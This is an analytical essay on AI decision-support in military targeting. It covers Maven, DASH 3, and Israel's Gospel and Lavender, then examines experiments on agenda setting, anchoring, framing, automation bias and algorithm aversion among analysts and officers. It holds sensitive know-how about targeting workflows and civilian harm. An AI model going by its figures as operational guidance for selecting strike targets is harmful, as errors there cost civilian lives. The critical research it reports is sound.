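Small error rates add up over these steps. If detection, matching, scoring and summarising were each right 95 per cent of the time, with independent errors, all four would be right in only about 81 per cent of cases. This figure is only a rough guide, because real errors are seldom independent and people may catch some along the way.

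Testers can judge software more directly when it proposes how to carry out an attack. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, from the Air Force Test Center, reports initial results from an American Air Force experiment called DASH 3. AI systems produced courses of action in under a minute, and 97 per cent of the best system's options were viable and tactically valid. People typically took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their options met that standard. This compares the best machine with typical people, but the gap is too large for that to explain all of it.

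An earlier test went less well. Breaking Defense (2025) reported subtle errors in the AI's plans, which are harder to catch than absurd ones and take more expertise to correct. In one example, from Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, the AI chose the wrong sensor for the weather. The developers had two weeks to build their software, and the DASH 3 results suggest that such errors quickly became less common. But the testers were rating the plans rather than the choice of target, so a plan to bomb the clinic could rate well if its fuel, timing and route were correct.

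### Maven Smart System

Palantir's Maven Smart System puts most of these jobs on one screen. It is part of Project Maven, which the Pentagon founded in 2017. Google withdrew from the project in 2018 after employee protests, and Palantir then became the main industry partner. Project Maven also includes the models that detect objects. Maven Smart System combines their output with other intelligence and displays it on a map.

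A yellow box on the screen marks a potential target, and a blue one marks friendly forces or a no-strike area. A school that analysts never put on the no-strike list presumably gets no blue box. In public Pentagon demonstrations described by CSIS, a user selects a detection and compares the available aircraft or weapons by distance, fuel and time to strike. An algorithm can rank these options. The user then orders the attack and watches the result.

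Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, said in March 2026 that this work used to take eight or nine systems, with people moving detections between them by hand. Drew Cukor, Maven's founding director, recalled spending 97 per cent of the time gathering data and 3 per cent analysing it. The process was inefficient, but each transfer may have given someone a chance to notice a mistake. CSIS concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour, but its article gives no error rate to support this.

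Probasco, who interviewed soldiers, officials and contractors and watched one of the development exercises, reports that the Army's 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to match the performance of a famously efficient targeting cell from the Iraq war, with about 20 people where the older cell had more than 2,000. Hvylya's *Palantir's Maven System Plans Iraq-Scale Operations With a Fraction of the Staff* reports that Joe O'Callaghan, who led the corps' work on Maven, said that with the system, a staff one-tenth the size could plan a campaign as large as the Iraq war. Both figures measure output per person, not how many of the targets were correct.

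Probasco also mentions a goal for units to make 1,000 decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets. If 20 people shared those decisions equally, each would have 72 seconds per target. In 2024 a senior targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could decide on 80 targets an hour with Maven and 30 without it, which works out to 45 seconds per target instead of two minutes. Two minutes was already very little time, so the haste is not all due to the software.

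The public accuracy figures are old and describe an earlier generation of models. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, against 84 per cent for human analysts. NGA's *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* claims that the agency's models now "meet or exceed" human performance in detecting, classifying and tracking objects, but gives no percentages. Whitworth judged a year's progress by speed, saying that latency had improved by 80 per cent. Maven's years-long exemption from freedom-of-information requests, which Lawfare notes, may be part of the reason that current accuracy figures are missing. A current detection rate would be useful, but it would not show what people do inside the clinic, which is the question that matters there.

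The war with Iran in 2026 was Maven's largest test. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours, including the school in Minab, and CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. But Manson, who wrote a book on the project, says in Tech Policy Press' *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* that the pace is not necessarily due to AI, although Central Command's commander and spokesperson have both confirmed using a variety of AI tools.

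After three weeks the campaign settled at 300 to 500 targets a day, according to a CSIS count in Al-Monitor (2026). One likely explanation for the slower pace is that staff had prepared many of the first day's targets before the war. Aircraft and munitions may also have limited the later pace more than analysis did. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment to Al-Monitor on Maven's performance.

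There is good evidence that Maven speeds up analysis, but much weaker evidence on whether it changes which places get attacked. Speed and target selection are hard to separate, because a force that can process 1,000 targets in a day instead of 100 can attack 900 places it would otherwise have left alone that day.

### Gospel and Lavender

Reports on two Israeli systems, Gospel and Lavender, deal more directly with who and what gets attacked. Gospel proposes buildings and other structures as targets, and Lavender proposes people.

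Wood and colleagues list Gospel's inputs as drone footage, intercepted communications and surveillance of how people move. In *Expedient or Reckless?*, Elliott (2024) makes an educated guess that when several reports on a militant mention the same location, the software suggests that location, which in Gaza would probably be his family's home. That would make Gospel mainly a matching program, and a correct match would show where the man lives but not that the house has any military use.

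Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that the division using Gospel produced 100 targets a day in the May 2021 war, compared with 50 a year in Gaza before. Officials likened the process to a factory, according to a Guardian report quoted by OODA Loop. In the war that began on 7 October 2023, Israeli forces struck more than 22,000 targets in about two months. The military credited Gospel with finding combatants and equipment quickly while reducing civilian casualties, but critics quoted in OPB's *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (2023) called it unproven at best.

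A report on the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America found that Gospel had data on what was a target but not on what wasn't, because the military had discarded intelligence that analysts had examined and rejected. A program trained without such negative examples has little basis for rejecting a building, and Pierson says they often matter as much as positive ones.

The main account of Lavender is an investigation by +972 Magazine and Local Call, which AI Incident Database's *‘Lavender’* (2024) reproduces. The investigation relies on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, who said that Lavender rated almost everyone in Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant, and that at its peak it marked 37,000 people.

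In earlier wars, the officers said, the army attacked militants in their homes only if they were senior, and staff built each case by hand. After 7 October it decided that any member of Hamas's military wing could be attacked at home, whatever his rank. The army had not routinely tracked junior members, so it needed software, Lavender, to carry out the policy people had chosen. An officer identified in the investigation as B. said they were under constant pressure to find more targets and attacked at a lower threshold on days when they didn't have enough. At times the definition of an operative was so broad that the list filled up with police and civil defence workers.

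According to the officers, the army approved general use of Lavender about two weeks into the war, after intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of its selections and found that 90 per cent were correctly linked to Hamas. If that rate had held for all 37,000, about 3,700 people would have been on the list by mistake. But accuracy measured at one threshold is a poor guide to accuracy at a lower one. In the invented district above, loosening the threshold cut the share of correct names from 65 to 28 per cent. The test may also have been too lenient, because a person can be linked to Hamas without being a fighter. One source said the developers had trained Lavender partly on data about civil defence workers.

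The officers said Lavender mistakenly flagged some men because they shared a name and nickname with an operative, and some people because they used a phone that an operative had once owned. Another program, "Where's Daddy?", signalled when a marked man entered his family home. On several occasions, the sources said, the air force bombed a house when the target wasn't there, because officers had not verified his location in real time.

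B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each junior target, just long enough to check that the voice was a man's. This check can catch a phone that has passed to a fighter's wife, but not one that has passed to his brother. An examination of expected civilian harm still followed, but by his account he spent only those 20 seconds checking whether the person was a legitimate target.

The Israeli military rejects this account. It told +972 and Local Call that the tools only assist officers and that an analyst must independently verify every target. It told the Guardian that Lavender is "simply a database" for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of confirmed operatives whom the army could attack. Two Israeli academics, Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan, also dispute that human review is a rubber stamp. They call the software a very preliminary part of the process, after which senior intelligence officers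 and legal advisers examine its recommendations in a "target room". Mimran adds that these reviewers sometimes reject the recommendations.

Elliott, a war crimes researcher, thinks both sides may be telling the truth, because the military is describing how the process is supposed to work and the officers are describing how people used the tools in the first weeks. He notes that the military has not explicitly denied the 20-second checks. He also points to the pace of the bombing, which reached 3,600 targets in 100 hours (36 an hour), and estimates that perhaps ten lawyers were on duty at a time.

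The reconciliation is plausible, but the arithmetic gives it little support. Ten lawyers handling 36 targets an hour would have almost 17 minutes for each, fifty times as long as 20 seconds. The figures also cover the first four days of the war, well before the date the officers gave for Lavender's general approval. The person who spent 20 seconds was an intelligence officer, not a lawyer. Elliott's numbers are evidence of a rushed campaign, but they barely affect the credibility of B.'s claim.

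Cox, a former military lawyer who says he took part in thousands of target reviews, replied sharply to Elliott that having a lawyer review every file is good practice but not always possible in a large war, so the lack of such review does not prove a permissive attitude. He also urged extreme caution about unnamed sources. That is reasonable, although six officers describing the same procedure deserve more weight than one would.

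RUSI, a British defence think tank, accepts in *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* that nobody can fully verify the disputed claims unless the military gives access to its systems, but judges that the evidence points to the military favouring speed over accuracy. A later NZ Herald article describes a debate over whether intelligence from AI was getting enough scrutiny, and cites internal critics who think the technology helped accelerate the death toll.

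Nobody in this dispute claims that the machines attacked on their own. +972 Magazine's *Why human agency is still central to Israel’s AI-powered warfare* states that Israel is not relying on fully autonomous weapons in Gaza. A ban on autonomous weapons would not have affected Lavender's list or its threshold, whether officers spent 20 seconds or an hour on each name.

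## How analytic products shape commanders' decisions

A commander's decision starts from a list of proposed targets, whether software or a person compiled it. Most of the evidence here comes from experiments with human-written analysis, because psychologists studied how people use reports and lists long before AI produced any.

### What counts as influence

An analysis has influence to the extent that it changes what the force attacks. Measuring this requires comparing the attacks that follow from one analysis with those that would have followed from another analysis of the same situation. Suppose a force works from one report and hits 60 buildings. With a different report, it would also have hit 60, including 45 of the same ones. Using the first report instead of the second then caused 15 attacks and prevented 15 others, although the total is the same.

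A report's influence on a commander's decision is separate from its accuracy. A correct report that moves an attack from a clinic to a barracks has a lot of influence, while a false report about a building the commander was going to bomb anyway has none. The size of the influence also depends on what the targeting is compared with, and for AI the useful comparison is usually the target list that the same staff would have drawn up without the software. Armies rarely get to observe that list, which is one reason the effect of systems like Maven is so hard to measure.

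An analysis can influence attacks in three ways. Through agenda setting, it determines which places a commander considers. Through anchoring, a first figure or judgement pulls all later ones towards it, even when new evidence should move them further away. Through framing, wording and stated confidence affect the commander's choice even when the underlying facts are the same.

### Setting the agenda

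Suppose a force could attack 10,000 sites in a region. Analysts propose 1,000 of them and the commander approves 950. Of the 9,050 sites the force leaves alone, the analysts excluded 9,000 and the commander excluded 50, or about half of one per cent.

That figure makes the commander look almost irrelevant, which is somewhat unfair because most of the 9,000 sites are presumably bakeries, bus stops and other places that no commander would have bombed. If only 1,500 sites were serious candidates, the analysts excluded 500 of them, and the commander's share of the exclusions rises to 50 out of 550, or 9 per cent. Nobody can tell from the list how many serious candidates there were.

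Counting exclusions also gives each one equal weight, although some can prevent far more deaths than others. Suppose the 950 approved strikes would each kill one civilian on average, while the 50 rejected ones would each have killed 20. The commander's vetoes then reduce the toll from 1,950 civilian deaths to 950. The commander made only half of one per cent of the exclusions but cut civilian deaths by about half.

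A high approval rate alone doesn't show whether a commander reviews proposals carefully. Approval of 95 per cent could mean that the guidance is clear and analysts have learned not to propose what the commander refuses, but a commander who signs everything without reading it would have much the same rate.

Still, if 100 of the 1,000 proposals misidentify a building, a commander who rejects 50 proposals leaves at least 50 of those mistakes on the list. A commander who can't tell the bad files from the good ones, and so in effect rejects at random, would remove only about five. A veto can also remove the clinic from the list but can't add the real barracks that the analysts overlooked. The commander can ask for more proposals, but first has to suspect that something is missing.

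Some experimental evidence suggests that a list of possible responses affects experienced officers even when they are free to ignore it. St. John (1998), in *The Impact of a Response Management Tool on Air Warfare Tactical Decision Making*, showed 16 American naval officers printed screens from an imaginary scenario in the Persian Gulf. Each screen described an aircraft near their ship and listed responses they might order, and they had 15 seconds to decide. For aircraft that seemed to be commercial, one version of the list contained only the five mildest responses, such as monitoring, while another contained the full range, including aggressive ones. St. John told the officers that the lists were only suggestions and that they could order something else or do nothing.

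The officers gave milder orders when they saw the short list, although the aircraft were the same and the officers rated them no less threatening. The short list affected the eight most experienced officers as strongly as the other eight. In a third version, St. John showed the full list but used colour to mark which responses suited the aircraft. The officers then chose much as they did from the plain full list, so leaving an option out had a much larger effect than advising against it.

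This was a small experiment, and choosing a response to one aircraft is different from choosing among buildings to bomb. The lists made no significant difference for aircraft that appeared hostile, though St. John reports that an earlier experiment found an effect for those aircraft too. The short list led these officers to respond less forcefully, so a narrow set of options can restrain force as well as encourage it.

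The unchanged threat ratings are probably the most useful result for understanding targeting. A commander can truthfully tell an investigator that the analysts didn't change his or her mind about a building, even though they may have had a large influence by determining which buildings the commander considered.

The order of a list may matter even among the entries that a commander reads. Martin Tolcott, who once ran psychological research at the US Office of Naval Research, reviewed this field in a paper in Collyer's *The 27th International Applied Military Psychology Symposium* (1992). He describes studies of firefighters by the psychologist Gary Klein, who found that trained people seldom compare several options. They recognise a familiar kind of situation, recall what worked last time, imagine doing it again, and go ahead if they see no problem. Commanders who decide this way would tend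 to accept the first workable proposal, even if a better one came later in the list.

### Anchoring on the first judgement

Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman gave the classic demonstration of anchoring in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). In front of their subjects, they spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65. They asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than that number, and then asked for an estimate. The median estimate was 25 per cent among people who saw 10 and 45 per cent among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

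Unlike the subjects, who had every reason to ignore the wheel, an officer has good reason to give some weight to the first judgement in a target folder, because a trained analyst looked at evidence before making it. The question is whether later evidence changes that judgement as much as it should.

Tolcott, Marvin and Lehner (1989), in *Expert decision-making in evolving situations*, gave American Army intelligence analysts a realistic battlefield scenario and asked which route the enemy would most likely take to attack, and how confident they were. The analysts then revised their judgements three times as new reports came in, some supporting their first answer and some contradicting it.

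Analysts were generally confident, and their confidence tended to rise, whichever route they had initially chosen. They looked for supporting reports and gave them significantly more weight. They usually recognised contrary reports, but often treated them as neutral and sometimes as enemy deception.

These analysts started with different answers, received the same information, and tended to become surer of what they already thought. Enemies do try to deceive, so it is reasonable to be suspicious of a stray report, but the analysts can't all have been right to become more confident. Psychologists usually call this confirmation bias, a tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes. Its mechanism may differ from that of the wheel of fortune, but the practical result is similar, since the first judgement survives evidence that should have weakened it.

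Suppose an analyst thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that a two-storey block is a barracks, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. Under Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, the analyst multiplies those odds by how many times more likely the new evidence is if the block is a barracks than if it isn't. One report arrives that is twice as likely if the block is a barracks, and another that is twice as likely if it isn't. The first doubles the odds and the second halves them, so the chance should stay at 60 per cent.

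If the analyst instead discounts the contrary report and divides the odds by 1.2 rather than 2, the odds become 2.5 to 1, or 71 per cent. After three such pairs of reports, the analyst is 87 per cent sure that the block is a barracks, even though the evidence was evenly balanced. A colleague who started at 40 per cent and discounted the supporting reports by the same amount would be 87 per cent sure that it wasn't.

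Under Bayes' theorem, the order of the reports does not affect the final answer, as long as people judge each report correctly. Adelman and Bresnick (1992), in *Examining the effect of information sequence on Patriot air defense officers' judgments*, examined whether this holds for officers who operate the Patriot, an American air-defence missile system. In *Examining the Effect of Information Sequence* (1995), they describe an experiment on the Patriot simulators at Fort Bliss, Texas. Under certain conditions, officers who received the same information in a different order identified aircraft differently and took different engagement actions. The experiment is closer to a real attack than most of the research because the order affected the officers' use of the weapon as well as their judgments.

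Officers don't always keep to their first judgement, however. Adelman's later talk, *Demonstrating the Effect of Context on the Information Processing of Patriot Air Defense Officers*, reported that officers gave more weight to early information when they could explain away the latest item, and more weight to the latest item when they couldn't. For the clinic, this suggests that the effect of contrary evidence would depend on how easily it could be explained away. A large red cross on the roof would be hard to explain away, but someone could suggest that women and children in the courtyard are the soldiers' families.

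Tolcott's review also describes follow-up experiments in which the bias was reduced by a short briefing on biases in judgement and by displays that showed how uncertain the enemy's positions were. Analysts were also more likely to pay attention to contrary evidence when they chose which items to ask about than when they were simply given them.

These results are encouraging, but a commander who approves a long target list is usually in the unfavourable condition, listening to a summary that the staff chose. The commander might do better by asking, "What would we expect to see if this were a clinic?"

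### Wording and stated confidence

Tolcott summarises a well-known finding that people choose differently between mathematically identical options depending on whether these are described in terms of lives saved or lives lost. They tend to avoid risk when the options look like gains and accept it when they look like losses. If that holds for commanders, they may accept more doubt about a target when the staff present the strike as a way to avoid losing a patrol.

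Target lists can be framed in many ways. The shorter list from the invented district could be headed "65 per cent fighters" or, just as accurately, "980 men who are not fighters, and 1,800 who are". Few staffs would write the second heading, and a commander might well react to it differently.

Intelligence reports usually express doubt in words like "probable". In *Behavioral Consequences of Probabilistic Precision* (2017), Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser compared the effects of verbal and numerical probabilities in survey experiments with national security professionals. Respondents who received numerical probabilities were less willing to support risky actions and more open to gathering further information than those who received verbal ones. Some officials fear the opposite effect, that percentages would look more scientific than they are and make leaders too ready to act.

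The same researchers found that when respondents had to estimate probabilities themselves, using numbers increased their overconfidence, especially among the people whose estimates were worst. A percentage may therefore make the reader more careful while making a weak analyst's error larger. The respondents were judging hypothetical cases, so the findings are only modest evidence about what a commander would do in a war, but they do count against the idea that replacing a number with "probable" is the cautious choice.

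People can learn to state their confidence accurately if they get enough feedback. Tolcott cites a 1977 study of American weather forecasters, which found that when they forecast a 70 per cent chance of rain, it rained very close to 70 per cent of the time. Forecasters find out the next day whether it rained, but an analyst who labels a building "probable barracks" may never learn whether it was one, particularly if nobody attacks it or the strike leaves only rubble. Without that feedback, it is difficult for the analyst or anyone reading the report to know how often "probable" labels are right.

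### Analysts' own biases and the usual remedy

The analysts who shape a commander's view have the same weaknesses in judgement as other people. The standard account is *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (1999) by Richards Heuer, a CIA veteran, who chose the experiments in cognitive psychology that seemed most relevant and explained them in language analysts could use. The book mostly applies general findings about human judgement to intelligence work, so it is not independent evidence that analysts show these weaknesses on the job.

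Heuer criticises "satisficing", or choosing the first explanation that seems good enough. For the two-storey block, "barracks" explains the vehicles, the phone call and the informant's story, so an analyst may stop there without asking whether "clinic" explains them too. In the online edition from the CIA's Center for the Study of Intelligence, Heuer compares biases with optical illusions, which still fool people who know how they work. That is a bit too pessimistic, because the short briefing Tolcott tested reduced the bias, though it didn't eliminate it.

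If awareness is not enough, a fixed procedure might help. Heuer designed one, the analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH), which is the best-known of the "structured analytic techniques" that intelligence agencies teach to make reasoning more explicit. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations across the top and the evidence down the side, marks whether each item is consistent with each explanation, and then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it.

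For the block, the columns might be barracks, clinic and warehouse. Vehicles outside are consistent with all three, so this barely helps to distinguish them. A queue of civilians at the door each morning counts against barracks and warehouse. The method's great attraction is that somebody has to list "clinic" as a possibility. But ACH does nothing about evidence that no sensor or analyst recorded, and the queue could be missing for that reason.

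Another weakness of ACH is that it gives no guidance on base rates (how common each possibility was to begin with). *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis* (Dhami, Belton and Mandel, 2019) reports a randomised test of ACH on a task in which base rates mattered. The participants were 50 analysts at a British intelligence organisation who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half took a half-day course in ACH and used it for the task, while the other half worked however they liked.

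The analysts had to judge which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population, and had 12 pieces of evidence, such as the language he spoke, with figures for how common each was in each tribe. Combining all of this with Bayes' theorem, and treating the pieces of evidence as independent, gives the following answer:

| Tribe | Attitude | Share of population | Chance that the man belongs to it |
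|---|---|---|---|
| Acanda | Hostile | 5% | 8% |
| Bango | Friendly | 20% | 15% |
| Conda | Hostile | 30% | 46% |
| Dengo | Friendly | 45% | 31% |

The man most likely belongs to the Conda, but ACH did not noticeably help the analysts to see this:

| | Trained in ACH | Not trained |
|---|---|---|
| Considered how informative each piece of evidence was | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
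| Relied only on supporting evidence | 1 of 25 | 4 of 20 |
| Chose the most likely tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |

About a third of each group got the right answer, compared with the quarter expected from random guessing. One benefit was that the trained analysts paid more attention to which evidence was informative. But only three of the 25 used the population shares, and only five followed the method's central rule of relying solely on the evidence against each tribe. Dhami and colleagues conclude that the evidence on confirmation bias is mixed and that ACH may increase inconsistency and error.

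Ignoring the tribes' shares of the population would matter a great deal if the question were whether to attack. The correct figures give a 54 per cent chance that the man belongs to one of the two hostile tribes. Treating all four tribes as equally common raises that chance to nearly 70 per cent. It also makes the Acanda, who are only a twentieth of the population, look about as likely as the Conda. This is the same error as forgetting how rare fighters are in a district, and a technique meant to make analysts more careful did not prevent it.

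Earlier tests of ACH were mostly very small. According to Dhami and colleagues, a 2008 study of 24 people found that the method reduced confirmation bias among those without experience in analysis but not among those with experience, partly because the experienced people were less biased to start with. In a larger test, reported in *Test of the analysis of competing hypotheses in legal decision-making*, Maegherman, Ask and colleagues gave 191 law students a criminal case with a main suspect. Some students learned ACH and the others got general information about biases. Both groups mostly chose questions that could clear the suspect and ended up with similar views of the suspect's guilt. Only about a third of the students who had learned ACH said they used its table.

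Confirmation bias, the problem the method is meant to solve, might be less common than the method's supporters think. In *Effects of task structure and confirmation bias in alternative hypotheses evaluation*, Dhami, Belton and colleagues (2024) gave Dutch military analysts tasks in which someone who counted only supporting evidence would choose a different explanation from someone who also considered the evidence against. Most of the 62 analysts did not show confirmation bias, and most took account of how credible each piece of evidence was.

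This result is hard to reconcile with that of the American analysts of 1989, probably because the details of the task matter. The Dutch analysts received evidence already sorted into consistent and inconsistent, whereas the American analysts had to interpret ambiguous reports themselves after committing to an answer. Targeting staff do both kinds of work. The person who writes the first entry in the folder is more like the Americans, while a reviewer with a tidy summary is more like the Dutch.

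*Developing expert political judgment*, a 2016 article on four years of forecasting tournaments sponsored by the American intelligence community, reports that less than an hour of training in probability improved accuracy by 6 to 11 per cent. Accuracy was measured by Brier scores, which penalise forecasts according to how far they are from what happened. Practice also helped. But many target files, unlike tournament questions, don't have answers that everyone eventually learns.

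### From the laboratory to a targeting staff

It is unclear how much of this applies to a staff with lawyers, several reviewers and a commander who has to answer for the result. Spellman (2011), in *Individual Reasoning*, a chapter on the science behind intelligence analysis, says that most reasoning errors affect experts as well as novices and are hard to remove. Hubal, Staszewski and Marrin (2007), in *Overcoming Decision Making Bias*, are more sceptical about using laboratory findings to explain real intelligence failures. Both points are fair. The tests with Army analysts and with Patriot and naval officers suggest that these effects aren't limited to students, but they don't measure how often an effect changes a real strike.

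Several reviewers ought to catch more errors than one if they judge independently. Suppose each reviewer has a 30 per cent chance of noticing that the block is a clinic. Four independent reviewers would all miss it 24 per cent of the time. If all four start from the folder's description and are misled in exactly the same way, they would miss it 70 per cent of the time, the same as a single reviewer. Real staffs are somewhere in between. A lawyer brings a different background but usually works from the same description.

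Small experiments on groups have found similar effects. Adelman found that the order of information affected two-person Patriot teams as well as individuals. Dhami and colleagues describe a 2008 study of nine three-person student groups in which confirmation bias was stronger when the members began with similar beliefs. That suggests a staff gains more from a reviewer who starts out doubtful than from another who has read the same briefing. Rank could make the bias worse, since a captain may be reluctant to reopen a question that a colonel considers settled.

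Early commitment isn't always harmful. Lussier (1992), in *Early Decisions and Concurrent Option Comparison in Problem Solving Groups*, had groups of American Army captains plan how to buy training equipment, distribute it around the country and staff it within a budget. Groups that had to pick a candidate plan early produced much better solutions than groups that worked in their usual way or compared several plans side by side. Lussier explains that choosing early suits problems where most of the work is building a workable plan, and is less suited to choosing among options that are easy to list.

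Targeting requires a staff to identify the target and plan the attack. Once the staff has correctly identified a building as a barracks, settling early on a plan may save time and avoid mistakes. It is much more dangerous to settle early on the identification, because if the building is actually a clinic, a good plan makes the strike on it more likely to succeed.

Of the three routes, agenda setting should carry over most easily to a large staff. It can affect even a commander who reasons correctly, because the commander has limited time and works from a list that somebody else compiled. Extra reviewers can catch bad entries, but they see the same list and will rarely notice what is missing. Anchoring probably carries over in part, and how much depends on whether reviewers form their own view of the evidence or start from someone else's. The evidence on framing is the least specific to targeting.

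People may also respond differently when the first judgement comes from software. To test this, Kahn, Horowitz and Resnick Samotin (*What is Human in Judgment?*, 2026) gave 236 West Point cadets advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst.

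## Whether people catch a machine's errors

The cadets had to decide whether an aircraft in a picture belonged to their own side or to the enemy. Kahn and colleagues taught them to judge by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds with immediate feedback, each cadet saw ten pictures that hid part of the aircraft, with ten or seven seconds for each. In most rounds the cadets gave an answer, read an adviser's opinion, and then kept or changed their answer. The researchers described the adviser, whether algorithm or analyst, as either extensively tested and trained or still in training. They chose at random whether the advice was right.

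The cadets took part in May 2025. Kahn and colleagues compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university and had done the same task in 2022 as part of a nine-country survey.

The experiment examined two opposite failings. Automation bias means following a machine's advice when the available evidence shows it is wrong, or missing what the machine did not flag. Algorithm aversion means rejecting a machine's advice when it is right. A reviewer with automation bias might approve a strike on a clinic because the software labels it a barracks. Aversion can be just as deadly, as when the crew of the American cruiser Vincennes overrode correct data from their combat system and shot down an airliner in 1988.

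### What the cadets did with wrong advice

Kahn and colleagues limited their main comparison to the algorithm's advice in the five easier rounds, in which a careful person could check the advice against the picture.

| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Trials counted | 516 | 1,592 |
| Switched to a wrong answer on the algorithm's advice | 20 (3.9%) | 143 (9.0%) |
| Did not switch when the advice was correct | 229 (44.4%) | 718 (45.1%) |
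| Estimated rate of following advice when it was wrong | 8.3% | 18.2% |

The figures in the last row are about twice those in the second because they cover only trials in which the algorithm's advice was wrong. The cadets' 516 trials also include those in which it was right. The advice was wrong about half the time, so the cadets made their 20 errors in roughly 258 trials, or just under 8 per cent, and the public made its 143 in roughly 796, or 18 per cent. The figures of 8.3 and 18.2 per cent come from a regression on the wrong-advice trials alone, which also adjusts for age, sex, practice scores and attitudes to AI. They are the better guide to how often people follow a machine's wrong advice.

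These figures slightly understate how often wrong advice misled people, because someone who had already misidentified the aircraft and then received the same wrong answer as advice had nothing to switch to and so didn't count as misled. During practice, the cadets identified 77 per cent of the aircraft correctly and the public 52 per cent. If their first answers in the easier rounds were about that good or somewhat better, wrong advice led the cadets to abandon about a tenth of their correct answers and the public roughly a quarter to a third.

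The 45 per cent figure needs more caution. If the cadets received correct advice in about 258 trials and failed to follow it in 229, they rejected good advice nearly nine times out of ten, which is hard to believe. The 229 probably include every case in which a cadet had already answered correctly and had no reason to change. Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure can't separate distrust of the algorithm from confidence in one's own answer. If a little under a quarter of the cadets' first answers were wrong, correct advice gave them about 60 chances to fix a mistake, and they took 29, so by this rough estimate they missed about half of these chances.

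The cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested. Whether the adviser was an algorithm or a person made almost no difference. Responding this way is sensible if the description is true, but in a headquarters the description may come from the people who built or bought the software.

Kahn and colleagues suggest that military education, including West Point's teaching on AI, may explain why the cadets did better. That is possible, but in the regression neither a person's background in AI nor their practice score predicted who would follow wrong advice. The cadets also took part three years after the public did. Fewer than half of the invited cadets completed the survey, so those who did may have been unusually conscientious.

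### When the machine's answer comes first

The experiment's main limitation for targeting is that everyone judged first and saw the advice afterwards. A person who has just answered "friendly" has a view to defend, and any anchoring on a first judgement favours their own. An officer who opens an entry on a target list has formed no view of the building, sees it already labelled as a barracks, and has to think of "clinic" unprompted. The cadets' 8.3 per cent could therefore be much too low for target nomination, though we can't estimate by how much from this experiment.

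The design also left out errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine didn't flag it. Participants judged pictures they were given and never had to notice an aircraft that the algorithm had overlooked. In targeting, the equivalent would be the queue of patients that the detection software never marked.

In an Australian experiment, the machine's output was on the screen while people decided, which is closer to the usual order of events. Dobos, Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues, in *Do AI-Enabled Decision-Support Systems Improve Ethical Choices on the Battlefield?*, gave 81 trainee officers control of a simulated remote gun and showed each one 12 film clips. In some clips a stranger approached with a rifle, and in others with a camera or a phone. The trainees could shoot only if they positively identified hostile intent. Some clips carried labels like those of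 object-recognition software, some of them wrong.

The software's labels made no detectable difference to the trainees' decisions, whether the labels were right or wrong. Dobos and colleagues think the trainees trusted their own eyes enough to give the software little weight. With 81 people making 12 decisions each, the study could easily have missed a small effect. Still, the result counts against the idea that people defer to any label a computer shows them.

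People who make their own judgment before hearing a machine's can also be very easy to sway. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, ran two simulations of drone warfare, one with 135 people at a university and one with 423 people online. Participants saw eight images in a row, each for about two-thirds of a second and marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to remember which symbol it had carried. A robot that had warned them it could make mistakes then gave an opinion, which was chosen at random. Participants answered again and decided whether to fire a missile.

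When the robot disagreed, participants reversed their identification 58 per cent of the time in the first experiment and 67 per cent in the second. Their accuracy fell from 72 per cent on their first answers to 54 per cent after the robot disagreed in the first experiment, and from 65 to 41 per cent in the second, which is below the 50 per cent expected from random guessing.

These participants weren't soldiers, and Holbrook and colleagues stress that the task does not resemble real military procedure. The comparison with the other experiments is still informative, because Holbrook's participants had only a fading memory of a symbol and nothing left to check. The Australian trainees could look at the man and see a camera, and in the easier rounds the cadets could compare the tail with their guide. Holbrook's participants who gave way had also rated their initial confidence lower, at about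 50 out of 100, compared with 66 or 67 for those who held firm.

Other differences between the experiments, such as the use of a talking robot, may explain part of the gap, but the ability to check seems the most likely main reason. That ability matters a great deal for targeting, where a building's function usually has to be inferred because a reviewer can't see it.

### Soldiers who distrust the machine

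A much larger study of soldiers found aversion to a computer's strike proposals rather than deference. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), which Shereshevsky, Ryan Shandler and Michael Gross published in July, tested whether people approve strikes more readily when a computer proposes them (Shereshevsky 2026, *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields*). According to the abstract reproduced by Schneier (2026) in *AI for Military Support*, the study used a close replica of a real targeting system in two experiments with a total of 2,015 Israeli military personnel.

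Participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers rather than the software, especially if the strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. The gap disappeared when they received more detailed information. Shereshevsky reports no evidence of automation bias and criticises legal scholars for treating it as established. The criticism is fair, since many of them assume that people will defer to software without testing whether they do.

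However, this comparison between sources doesn't show whether participants could tell a good proposal from a bad one. If suspicion of the software leads a reviewer to reject more proposals at random, the reviewer approves fewer wrong targets, but the share of errors among approved targets stays about the same.

For the same reason, more detail may not always be an improvement. The added detail made participants as willing to act on the software's information as on a human officer's. That is good if the detail helps them spot mistakes, but detail from the same faulty record as the proposal could make a wrong target more convincing.

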